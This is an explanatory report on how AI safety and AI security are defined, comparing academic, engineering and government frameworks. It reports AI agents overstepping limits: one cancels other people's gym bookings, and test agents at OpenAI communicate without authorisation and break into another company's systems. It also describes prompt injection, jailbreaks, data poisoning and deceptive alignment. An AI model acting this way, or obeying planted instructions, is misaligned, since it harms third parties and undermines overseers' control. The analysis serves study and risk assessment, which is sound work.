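| Skewed data make hiring software reject older applicants | Fairness, and arguably an accident | Safety | Safety | Safety | Safety |
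| A fraudster asks a chatbot for scam letters and it writes them | Abuse | Neither, or security | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| A thief copies a company's AI model | Security | Security | Security | Security, and safety if the theft harms anyone | Security |

There is little dispute about how to classify the invented dose or the stolen model. The fraudster, who intends the harm but does not attack the chatbot, is harder to classify. The formal definitions of Lin and colleagues leave this case out because they limit safety to unintended harm and security to interference with the system. Elsewhere in the paper, they list deliberate misuse as a security threat, which covers the fraudster but goes beyond their formal definition of security.

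*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors check companies' "safety and security" claims together. It lists four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. An auditor using this list would investigate the scam letters without having to decide whether they were a safety or a security problem. A company with separate safety and security teams would still have to decide which team should fix the problem.

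### The scope of the International AI Safety Report

Experts can also change what "AI safety" covers by changing which risks they study. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) kept the three groups of risks from the first edition but shortened its list of risks.

| Group | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks |
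| Malfunctions | Reliability, bias, loss of control | Reliability, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Jobs, unequal research capacity, market concentration, environment, privacy, copyright | Jobs, human autonomy |

The second edition concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise from the most capable AI systems. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope partly to complement other work, including that of a United Nations scientific panel on AI. They did not argue that bias and privacy were unimportant or fell outside safety. The glossaries of both editions define a hazard as an event or activity that could cause harm, but the 2025 examples of harm included social disruption and environmental damage, while the 2026 examples were only loss of life and injury.

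Even the shorter list is broader than most engineering definitions of safety. Guide 51 covers harm to people's health, to property and to the environment, so the loss of a job would fall outside its definition. Both editions also include misuse as a main category, although many engineers would assign it to security. Dobbe approved of the first edition's breadth and called its main conclusions comprehensive and informative about problems in the usual approaches to AI safety.

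### The framework of Qi and colleagues

Qi and colleagues compare how safety and security specialists have usually worked, using four dimensions. They do not try to settle the definitions. Here is the comparison for an AI system that advises nurses on doses.

| Dimension | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Objective of protection | Keep bad advice from harming patients | Keep the model, its data and its safeguards intact |
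| Threat model | Unusual patients, or gaps in the training data | Someone who alters the training data or hides instructions in a patient's file |
| Problem framing | How often is the advice wrong, and how badly? | What is the worst advice an attacker could cause? |
| Governance and liability | Rules and specialists for preventing accidents | Rules and specialists for stopping attackers |

The first three dimensions largely match distinctions engineers already use: the direction of harm, intent, and average versus worst-case harm. These distinctions also affect how researchers judge a protective measure. In security research, a single successful attack is often enough to discredit a defence, even one that prevents most accidents.

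Qi and colleagues admit that the threat models do not clearly cover people who type hostile inputs into a chatbot out of curiosity or for fun, without wanting to harm anyone. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting offensive messages in 2016 after users provoked it. Designers who plan only for well-meaning users and determined criminals may overlook people like this.

The fourth dimension is about institutions. Whether research is labelled safety or security can affect who gets money for it. The US National Science Foundation had a funding programme for safe learning systems that explicitly excluded research on protecting those systems from adversaries. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded that work separately. When rules mention only safety or only security, the other can be neglected. For example, the FDA already required medical device manufacturers to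 manage risk, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress passed a law on the subject in 2022.

Liability may differ too. If a company releases an AI model with no safeguards and the model causes harm, a US court could hold the company liable. If the company followed best practice and a user deliberately bypassed the safeguards, the court might decide that the user caused the harm. Qi and colleagues stress that the law on this is unsettled, and that the industry has no agreed best practice against such attacks.

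They also worry about misunderstandings between countries. American negotiators might propose an agreement on "AI safety" and mean it to include security, while other governments expect to discuss only accidents. Russian has a single word, *bezopasnost*, for both safety and security, and Chinese also uses one word for both. In past nuclear negotiations, the United States often found it easier to share safety techniques than security techniques, because sharing security techniques could reveal weaknesses in its own systems. The two sides therefore had to be clear about which they were discussing.

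Qi and colleagues argue that AI companies neglect security, and as evidence they counted words in Meta's report on its Llama 2 language model. "Safety" appeared 299 times and "security" five times, never in a discussion of AI security. The counts show that Meta preferred the word "safety", but by themselves they are weak evidence of neglect, because a company can discuss attacks under other names, such as "red teaming", which in AI usually means probing a model for harmful outputs.

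The framework works best as a checklist. A hospital buying the dosing system can ask about each row of the table, which makes it less likely to overlook attackers or accidents. The framework cannot settle what to call a particular incident, because different rows can fit different terms. If an attacker alters the training data and a patient dies, the threat model is a security one, but the death is the kind of harm that safety work is meant to prevent. Other writers want firmer boundaries, including the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, who would keep alignment, system safety and security separate.

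### Should AI safety cover every harm from AI?

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini want a single broad definition of AI safety. Under their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety exactly when it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI. Work on biased hiring, surveillance, lost jobs, AI-assisted terrorism and AI systems that escape human control would all count.

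They think many researchers accept this definition in principle but use a narrower one in practice. Under the "Catastrophic Conception", AI safety is only or mainly about disasters that future systems might cause. Under the "Engineering Conception", it is a branch of safety engineering, so a project has to use engineering methods to count as AI safety.

They first argue that only the broad definition explains why existing AI safety research belongs together. A language model can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because it learned from text containing both. A definition limited to catastrophes would separate these two problems, which have the same cause. It would also exclude many experiments that study existing models and have no particular connection to disasters. A definition limited to engineering would exclude both philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would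 seek power and proposals to license the largest models.

The exclusion under the Engineering Conception may be less sharp than Harding and Kirk-Giannini suggest. Safety engineers look for hazards before anything has gone wrong, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that research on badly specified rewards is a form of hazard identification. An engineer could say the same of an argument that a certain kind of machine would seek power, though licensing proposals are harder to include under this conception.

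In the second part of their argument, which is about consequences, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. In the first, funders choose projects only by how much harm they expect each to prevent, and governments consult whoever knows most about preventing harm. The other two do the same, but one considers only catastrophes and the other only engineering. Since a restriction can rule out good projects, they conclude that the first community would probably prevent the most harm.

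That conclusion follows almost automatically from the description of the first community, whose funders already choose projects by the harm they prevent. Real funders with a broad definition might instead spread their money thinly or follow fashion. A narrow definition also does little damage if another field covers what it leaves out. Fairness research, for example, has its own conferences. The paper responds that a field's boundaries influence which experts governments listen to, so people working on bias may be left out of discussions about AI safety. This claim about how institutions behave is plausible, but the paper supports it mostly with examples of how researchers describe the field.

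They consider the objection that work on catastrophes would get less attention. They reply that such work would still come first if it prevented more harm, though they suspect that it would not. Suppose that one project would save 1,000 lives for certain, while another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a disaster that would kill 100 million people. The expected number of lives saved by the second project is:

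0.0001 × 100,000,000 = 10,000

If the chance is 1 in 100 million, the second project saves one life on average. Nobody has the records needed to choose between these probabilities. A shared definition would let both projects compete for the same money, but the funders would still disagree about which one to fund.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition excludes work that aims at something other than reducing harm, such as justice for people whom AI has already harmed, or new forms of political representation. The boundary is not always clear. They include research on companies that gain too much power, but say that questions about power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm. A study of whether a government may use AI to decide welfare claims could fall inside or outside the definition, depending on how the researcher words the question.

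They also warn against "safety-washing", in which companies talk about distant disasters while resisting effective regulation. A broad definition has a similar weakness, because a company could describe a filter for rude words as AI safety research and do little about more serious dangers.

More importantly for engineers, the Safety Conception defines a field of research, while the standards and most of the definitions above describe a property of a system. A company could do a lot of AI safety research in this sense and still sell an unsafe product. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's practical advice, such as that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, suits their purpose, but a regulator could not use their definition to decide whether to approve the dosing system.

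### What governments mean

Regulators usually write their own definitions. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from January 2023, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed.

In NIST's list, "safe" is close to its meaning in ISO/IEC 25010, which concerns danger to life, health, property and the environment. "Secure" refers to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Software that wrongly rejects older applicants would therefore be unfair under NIST's list, whereas Cisco would call it unsafe. Qi and colleagues point out that NIST also directs readers to fields such as transport and healthcare for guidance on safety, and to its own Cybersecurity Framework for guidance on security.

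The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, does not define "AI safety". It defines "safety component" as a part of a product that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger property or people's health and safety. It separately requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure against cyberattack.

The Act and the International AI Safety Report use "systemic risk" differently. The report uses it for broad effects on society, such as unemployment, that go beyond the capabilities of any one model. In the Act, it means a risk that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most powerful general-purpose models and has a significant impact. A model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon might therefore pose a systemic risk under the Act, while the report would list that danger under malicious use.

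The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models mainly uses "safety" for measures that limit what a model does and "security" for measures that protect the model from theft. Bengio and colleagues report that the companies that signed the code include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute after the Bletchley summit and renamed it in 2025. In the British institute's 2023 founding document, the government defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, so misuse was part of the institute's work from the start. When the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it emphasised weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and said that the institute would not focus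 on bias or freedom of speech.

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in the same announcement that the institute's work would not change. This was only partly true, because the founding document had listed biased outputs among the things to test. But the institute still tests advanced models, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the central subject of the early AI safety literature. It also gives grants of up to £200,000 for projects that protect wider social systems, and helps to run the International AI Safety Report, whose title still includes "safety".

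In 2024 the US institute, part of NIST, described its purpose as helping to "advance the understanding and mitigation of risks of advanced AI". Qi and colleagues report that a panel of government advisers was already arguing at the time over how much "AI safety" should include. In June 2025 the Department of Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation.

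| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| New name | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Added or emphasised | A team on criminal misuse, with the Home Office | Assessing rival countries' AI, and opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation |
| Removed or narrowed | Bias and freedom of speech | Evaluations focus on "demonstrable" risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
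| Kept | Testing of advanced models, research on alignment | Voluntary agreements with developers, testing of advanced models |

Brundage and colleagues report that the two institutes have tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then addressed. So institutes without "safety" in their names still do work that many researchers would call AI safety.

The British institute's new name also uses "security" differently from Lin and colleagues, who mean protecting an AI system from attackers. The government mainly meant protecting the public from people who use AI as a weapon, which Amodei and colleagues called abuse. The institute also studies attacks on AI systems, so a company that asked it about "AI security" would need to explain which kind it meant.

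On 29 September 2026, an executive order directed US federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The order did not change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Early writers on AI safety used "superintelligence" only for machines far more capable than any person.

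## What is gained and lost when AI safety borrows engineering methods?

AI developers have borrowed engineers' methods as well as their words. They write safety cases, pay bug bounties and hire red teams. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that developers often leave out what makes these methods work, so the familiar names give people a false sense of safety. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf wrote the paper for the security company Trail of Bits in March 2023 and posted it on a preprint server in June 2026.

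### Is an aligned system a safe one?

Khlaaf objects mainly to treating alignment as safety. In engineering, a system requirement is something a system must do to meet people's intent or needs. Alignment has the same aim, so Khlaaf classes it as a system requirement. A safety requirement limits the harm a system may do, even when it does exactly what people wanted. Her example is a self-driving car approaching a turn.

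| System requirement | Safety requirement |
|---|---|
| The car must move into the correct lane for the turn | The car must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared |

Suppose the car cuts in, and the driver behind has to slow from 20 to 14 metres per second in two seconds. The car is in the correct lane, so it has met the system requirement. But the other driver had to brake at 3 metres per second squared, so the car has broken the safety requirement:

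(20 − 14) ÷ 2 = 3

One reply is that preventing harm can itself be part of the intent. People who want a car to turn left also want it not to endanger anyone, so a car that cuts in front of others does not match their values. Khlaaf accepts that developers may specify alignment this way, but says they would still need a risk assessment and extra oversight, because a complex system with well-meant specifications can cause harm that nobody has considered.

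A case in *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) supports both sides. A US healthcare model judged how ill patients were by the cost of their care. Because of wider inequalities, Black patients spend far less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Khlaaf could argue that the model met its specification and still caused harm. A defender of alignment could argue that the model did not match the developers' intent, which was to find the sickest patients. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure would hide it.

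So the reply rebuts Khlaaf's definition but not her practical advice. People can define alignment broadly enough to include safety, but telling a system to avoid harm does not show what will cause it. An AI adviser that always puts patients first can still recommend a fatal dose if a patient's weight is missing from the record.

Khlaaf also denies that alignment is part of safety, a position that is harder to defend for AI agents. In *AI Safety* (Lu and Bengio, 2026), a man in Australia asks an agent whether it can move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent discovers that the booking software lets it cancel other people's reservations, and removes the person at the front of the queue. The software should have checked whose reservation it was, but a better-aligned agent would not have cancelled it. Lu and Bengio treat alignment as a safety measure that is insufficient on its own,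 and combine it with limits on an agent's access, independent checks and monitoring.

### Rating a language model's bias

Khlaaf would start from hazards instead, using a version of the US military's severity and likelihood categories. One of her examples is a language model whose biased text harms some groups more than others. She rates the severity as Critical, the second highest of four categories, because discrimination could injure several people or cause serious errors for many. She rates the likelihood as Occasional, which in her example means between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The military matrix combines Critical and Occasional into a rating of Serious.

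Suppose an employer uses the model to summarise 20,000 job applications a year, and that the likelihood applies to each summary. The number of biased summaries would be between:

20,000 × 0.001 = 20

20,000 × 0.1 = 2,000

The employer might then hide applicants' names and ages from the model and repeat the assessment. If the likelihood fell to Remote, the next category down, the rating would improve to Medium.

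To complete the assessment, the employer has to state who could be hurt, how badly and how often, which a general promise of fairness does not require. The likelihood is the weak part because the top of its range is a hundred times the bottom, and Khlaaf leaves how to estimate it to future research. A machine learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so engineers cannot calculate a failure rate from the design.

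Although Khlaaf criticises loose terminology, she also had to widen the list of harms to make the method useful for language models. The military scale measures injury, environmental damage and financial loss. Hers, which builds on a 2022 analysis of code-writing models, adds incitement, manipulation, radicalisation and discrimination.

### Stating the operating conditions

Khlaaf would assess each use of a model separately, because a biased sentence does more damage in a summary of a job application than in a novel. She borrows the operational design domain from self-driving cars, where engineers use it to state the conditions under which a system is designed to work. They do this because a car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous in a city or in snow.

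Evidence from one setting can be misleading in another. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing told regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence to use it in the 737 MAX-8 airliner. The airliner's version had important differences, which nobody explained to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

Stating the conditions is not enough if a system keeps running outside them. In 2016 a Tesla driver in Florida died when the car, on Autopilot, failed to brake for a lorry crossing the highway. Dobbe cites the US investigators' findings that the automation could not identify the lorry, and that its design let drivers use it in ways the manufacturer had warned against.

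For AI systems in general, Khlaaf describes the operating conditions under five headings:

- the area of application
- the people involved, including those who label the training data
- the part of the system through which harm could arise
- protected characteristics, such as age or race
- assets, such as data and money.

Assessors choose an application and then look for hazards in combinations of the other four. For a program that recognises skin cancer, one combination is training data and race. If the training images include too few people with darker skin, the program may mistake their cancers for harmless marks.

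General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have no stated operating conditions. Khlaaf's sample lists contain 17 areas of application and 19 protected characteristics, which already make 323 pairs, and users can invent applications not on the list. She concludes that nobody can assess such a model for every task. Aviation regulators likewise approve a particular design against particular requirements rather than try to certify a "generic" vehicle.

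Dobbe went further in a response to the first International AI Safety Report, calling "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. The argument draws on what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Physical materials limit what a machine's designer can build, but software has no such limits, so programmers keep adding to it until nobody fully understands what it should do. For many safety-critical jobs, Dobbe would use a simpler model or no AI.

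This is good advice for a hospital choosing a dosing system, but it is less useful to a company that must decide whether to release a chatbot before anyone knows all its uses. Some hazards depend little on the intended setting. A model that can give terrorists a workable plan for a biological weapon is dangerous whether its developer meant it for schools or law firms, because terrorists will ignore the stated operating conditions. The developer so has good reason to test the model itself for such hazards, though the hospital must still assess its own use.

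### Failure modes and integrity levels

In failure modes and effects analysis, which dates from the 1940s, engineers list a machine's parts, the ways each part can fail and the effects of each failure. In 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues drew on this kind of risk analysis to propose how companies could audit the AI systems they build.

Khlaaf objects that the method suits hardware, whose parts have known functions and measurable failure rates. Every server and data store in a hiring system can work correctly while the model learns to reject older applicants. Auditors could answer that they can list "rejects older applicants" as a failure and look for causes without needing failure rates. That makes the method a useful checklist, but it still directs attention to one part at a time. Khlaaf would keep it for individual components, as part of an assessment of the whole system.

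Safety integrity levels are harder to transfer. They start from a tolerable level of risk, and nobody has agreed on one for most uses of AI. For software, they also rely on careful design and checking. Khlaaf points out that many of the usual techniques do not work on a trained model, though they do work on the ordinary software around it. In one of her examples, a calculation in a self-driving car produces an invalid value instead of a speed limit, and the car accelerates uncontrollably. Conventional checks could catch that mistake. For the trained model, she suggests also documenting where its data came from.

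The numerical targets can also be misleading. At level 4, the strictest in IEC 61508, a safety function that acts rarely may fail on between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 demands. A chatbot filter that met this target but faced a million dangerous requests a day would let through between 10 and 100 of them. Even ten failures a day is about 400 million times the lowest failure rate that the standard lets engineers claim for a function in constant use.

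### Trials of STPA on AI systems

STPA, Leveson's method for analysing how a whole system is controlled, does not need failure rates. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried it on three AI systems in *From Silos to Systems*. One of them gathered information from people involved in each project, carried out the analysis, and checked the hazards against published work and with specialists. The other two reviewed the results.

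| System | Main information | Losses involving death or injury | Losses of performance, money or reputation | Other losses to people or society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A statistical model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies | One meeting and a published paper | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A learning program that sets insulin doses without a human decision | Monthly meetings for eight months with two researchers | 1 | 2 | 1 |
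| An image generator that artists use for storyboards | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The steps of STPA worked on all three systems, but the researchers had to adapt them. Only two of the 14 losses were deaths or injuries. The rest included the loss of patients' privacy and, for the image generator, the loss of creativity and diversity. An engineer working to IEC 61508 would not call the loss of creativity a safety problem, but STPA allows it as a loss because a loss can be anything that matters to those involved.

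Rismani and colleagues also had to let a component's role in the control diagrams change with the setting. The sepsis model normally gives a doctor information, but if the hospital requires doctors to follow its alerts, the model in effect controls the doctor. The researchers also added a kind of scenario they consider specific to AI, in which retraining or wider use changes what a system can do faster than people update its safeguards.

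The image generator raises Khlaaf's problem of unlimited uses, so the analysis covers only the making and publishing of a particular storyboard. The artist's prompts, the safety filters and the decision to publish all affect whether false or harmful images spread. This narrow scope makes the analysis manageable, but somebody has to repeat it for other uses.

The trial shows that analysts can apply STPA to quite different kinds of AI. But the researchers did not run a second analysis for comparison, so the trial does not show how many hazards the analysts missed or whether another team would have found the same ones.

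*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) also applies the method, in this case to a published argument for keeping an untrusted AI model under control. It identifies causes of unsafe actions that a less structured analysis might miss. Mylius recommends using STPA alongside tests of what models can do, and notes that the leading AI companies do not describe any structured method for finding hazards.

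*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to turn hazards into rules. One rule is that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. This rule is sensible, but a company can check compliance only by measuring those capabilities, and tests may not reveal all of them.

STPA takes a lot of expert time, so some engineers now use language models to help with it. A company that saves time this way has another system to analyse. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to one such tool. The hazards include the tool emailing a report with unresolved errors, and someone altering the system description to steer the analysis.

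### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases became formal practice in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Since 2024, AI researchers have proposed them for advanced models, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention them in their safety policies.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI safety cases start too late. Engineers develop a safety case from the beginning of a project and maintain it until they retire the system. Most AI safety cases argue only that a finished model is safe to release, usually because tests have not found dangerous behaviour. Aircraft makers test whether an engine survives a bird strike, but they also explain which design decisions make the aircraft safe.

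Some AI safety cases also lack an argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one that offers only evidence for its claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. The developers should explain why that evidence is enough, for example why a skilled attacker with more time and better tools would not get further than the testers did.

The comparison with aircraft is limited because aircraft engineers can explain why a wing holds, whereas AI developers cannot fully explain why a trained model behaves as it does. AI developers therefore have to rely more on tests, but they also make decisions that affect safety before testing begins. For example, they can remove information about weapons from the training data, or reject a design that would make the model's reasoning harder to read. A safety case could record these decisions and the reasons for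 them.

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Safety engineers have a similar worry about "paper safety", where a company writes a safety case to justify a decision it has already made. Feakins and colleagues answer that a good safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development. Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to examine a company's arguments as well as its test results, since test results need interpretation before they can support a conclusion about safety.

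Feakins and colleagues also sketch their own safety case. One of its hazardous events is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. This partly answers Khlaaf's objection, because misalignment becomes one hazard among several in ordinary safety engineering, and the developers have to argue that they have reduced its risk.

Google DeepMind's policy described using a safety case to set a target for a model's robustness. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), written by two members of the AI Now Institute, argues that the target should be set first, by a separate judgement about how much risk is acceptable, because otherwise the people who build the system also choose the standard it has to pass. The safety case should then show whether the system meets that target.

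### Trusting the AI less

According to *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), traditional safety engineering requires engineers to understand the behaviour of critical components almost completely, which is infeasible for machine learning. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) objects to the shift in attention from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI".

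Zhao summarises the approach as putting less trust in the AI component and guarding it with simpler components that engineers can check. On an infusion pump, for example, an AI program might recommend the dose while a separate limiter blocks anything above 10 millilitres an hour. Engineers can check the limiter without understanding the program, but the limiter would not block 8 millilitres an hour for a patient who needs 2.

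Guards of this kind work best when unsafe behaviour is easy to recognise. No simple program can decide whether a chatbot's medical advice is correct, and a guard on a self-driving car may itself need AI to recognise a cyclist. Lu and Bengio propose an AI guard for such cases. Their "Predictor" estimates the consequences of an agent's planned action. Other software then allows the action, blocks it or refers it to a person. The developers would not reward the Predictor for the effects of its forecasts, so that it has no incentive to manipulate anyone. But the Predictor is also a trained model that engineers do not fully understand, so Lu and Bengio combine it with conventional controls and independent monitoring.

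Dobbe would look beyond the software as well. He criticizes the International AI Safety Report for treating safety largely as the reliability of a model's outputs. The report's glossary defines a system as AI models combined with components such as filters and user interfaces, and leaves out the users. An analyst who used this definition could easily overlook safety measures such as training the staff or forbidding a particular use.

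Dobbe gives examples of an unreliable tool that is used safely and a reliable one that does harm. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but aviation uses them safely because pilots have newer measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes. Face recognition can be very reliable and still help an oppressive government persecute a minority. Dobbe also objects to calling harm from malfunctions "unintended" once developers can foresee it, because this can shift responsibility to users who had no way of knowing about the risk.

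This is mainly a criticism of emphasis. Dobbe acknowledges that the report recommends system safety methods and that it discusses how competition between companies weakens risk management. Kroll and colleagues similarly consider good results on model alignment, bias and robustness necessary for responsible design but insufficient to establish safety.

### Bug bounties, threat scores and red teams

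Companies pay bug bounties to outsiders who report vulnerabilities, and use threat scores to decide which ones to repair first. One scoring method, DREAD, rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. In 2021 Twitter ran a contest similar to a bug bounty to find bias in its photo-cropping software. Khlaaf doubts that security scores can rank such harms.

Suppose the software often cuts people with dark skin out of pictures. An assessor can judge the damage and the number of people affected, but "exploitability", which means how easily an attacker could use the flaw, doesn't fit because there is no attacker. A low mark for exploitability would reduce the total score, even though the harm happens without an attack. Khlaaf adds that such scores are subjective even in security, and that they rate individual weaknesses instead of the whole design. Her objection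 is weaker against the bounties themselves, because outsiders can still notice harms that a company's staff missed, and the company can rank those harms in another way.

The meaning of red teaming has changed more. In security, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. In AI, testers probe a model for harmful outputs, and developers use the results to improve the model. Khlaaf would call this stress testing, because the testers look for unusual inputs that make a system fail.

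Red teaming in the newer sense, asking a model for harmful outputs, does not test whether an organisation's staff would notice a problem and respond in time. A traditional red team could have tested this at OpenAI. Lu and Bengio report that in May 2026 the company noticed unauthorised communication between AI agents in its tests, but did not recognise the wider risk. The tests continued until security monitoring led to a broader investigation on 19 July, and by then the agents had broken into another company's systems.

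AI red teamers can reply that they often do act as attackers, for example when they try to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The new meaning does little damage if a company explains what its testers did. But if a hospital reads only that a model has passed "red teaming", it may wrongly assume that someone has tested the developer's defences.

### Do loose terms lower the accepted level of risk?

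Khlaaf and Myers West argue that redefined terms lead governments to accept more dangerous systems. They say no society has agreed how much risk AI may impose, so companies decide this themselves. When companies use established terms such as "safety case", officials may assume that the systems meet established standards. The supposed AI race with China also gives officials a reason to accept these systems quickly.

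They contrast this with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level of risk people accept in everyday life, with a design target at least a thousand times lower. For ten million exposed people, the upper limit would be 1,000 deaths a year. Many people would find that far too high, but they can object to it because it is a number. A promise that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" specifies neither how many deaths would count nor how likely they may be.

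Starr also thought that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies now do both. This is a strong criticism of companies that set their own limits, but traditional practice is less democratic than this contrast with AI companies suggests. Under the US military standard, a designated official accepts the risk, and under Guide 51 a standards committee or manufacturer often judges what society will tolerate.

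The claim that terminology itself leads people to accept more risk has weaker support. For example, the US Department of Defense set up Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate AI models for military use. The task force tested the models' general capabilities instead of following traditional safety practice, and ended with a new unit for rapid experiments. This shows that the department chose a different kind of test, but not that it accepted more deaths or that terminology was the reason. Officials who fear losing a race could also accept a high risk while using every term correctly. Many researchers who use "safety" to mean alignment want companies to release AI more slowly, which also fits poorly with the claim.

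*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a Department of Defense proposal, adapts the military standard's definitions of a hazard and a mishap. It replaces the standard's list of deaths, injuries, illnesses and damage with "harm", which it defines as an undesirable impact on individuals, property, the environment, society or mission outcomes.

The wider definition can make the assessment stricter because it covers cases the old list would miss because nobody is injured, such as software that falsely accuses soldiers of fraud. Kapusta and colleagues also want safety and security specialists to work together, because a safety board might approve a robot's mechanical parts without realising that a misleading image could make the robot move dangerously.

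The charge applies better to other parts of the framework. The framework is meant to speed up the military's adoption of AI, and it rules out "unacceptable" risk without giving a number. It keeps the standard's definition of risk, but the standard's severity categories have no scale for harm to society or to a mission. It also counts mission outcomes as harm, so the same word covers a failed operation and a dead civilian. An official could decide to use an unreliable targeting system because delay would "harm" the mission, and the definition would not require listing the expected deaths separately.

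## Is a jailbroken or misbehaving AI system a safety failure or a security failure?

A torn poster could confuse a military robot's vision as badly as an image an enemy designed to confuse it. The test of intent classifies the first case as a safety failure and the second as a security failure. The test of direction classifies them alike, because in both cases the environment first harms the system, which may then harm someone nearby. The two tests work well enough for the simpler failures of AI systems, but they work worst when no outsider attacks and the system itself acts against its operators' wishes, as happened at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

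### From ordinary errors to malicious users

Suppose a hospital uses an AI program trained on adult patients' records to recommend drug doses, and it recommends too high a dose for a premature baby. Nobody attacked the program, and the harm passes from the system to the patient, so this is a safety failure by both tests. Qi and colleagues list poor performance in unfamiliar conditions as a typical problem in AI safety research.

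An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model misread it. If an attacker alters a medical scan and a program then recommends the wrong drug, this is a security failure under the intent test. If we classify by direction instead, misleading the program is a security failure and harming the patient is a safety failure. Qi and colleagues class adversarial examples as attacks on a system's integrity, although the attacker changes only the input, not the model.

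In data poisoning, the attacker changes the model by tampering with the examples it learns from. A clerk who accidentally mislabelled the same examples in the same way would produce an identical model. The intent test therefore puts two identical models in different categories, and the hospital may never find out whether the errors in its data were deliberate. In both cases it can repair the model by correcting the data and training it again, but after an attack it must also find out how the attacker got in.

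Stolen weights are easier to classify. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model elsewhere. The theft is a security failure by both tests, even though the original model keeps working. If the thief then removes the safeguards from the copy and uses it for crime, the harm comes from a system the developer no longer controls.

Prompt injection usually involves an attacker who hides instructions, a model that follows them and a user who is harmed. Qi and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration in which hidden instructions made Amazon's business assistant, Q, write links that would send a user's conversation to an attacker. The intent is hostile, but Lin and colleagues add that a model that trusts its inputs too readily has a safety flaw, which attackers exploit. The flaw can also cause harm without an attacker. If a patient's file contains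 an old note saying "stop all medication before surgery", an AI agent that reads the file months later might cancel the patient's current prescriptions.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content its developer trained it to refuse. The user is the attacker and gets the output they asked for. Qi and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks, which break a model's own guardrails, from prompt injection, which harms the wider system that uses the model's output. Lin and colleagues use "prompt injection" for both, so readers of their advice need to check which attack it concerns. The intent test is hard to apply to jailbreaks because a criminal, a bored teenager and a researcher who plans to report the weakness can all type the same words.

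In the last case, a malicious user gets help from a model that is working as designed. The fraudster who wants scam letters might ask only for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice, then send it to people who owe nothing. The developer would want the model to answer such a request. This is a security matter if classified by intent, because the user is malicious, but a security team would find nothing to repair. It is a safety matter if classified by the direction of harm, because the system helps to harm people outside it and nobody has harmed the system. The manufacturer of an infusion pump faces the same difficulty when a nurse murders a patient with a working pump, using it as the manual describes.

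| Case | Intent | Direction |
|---|---|---|
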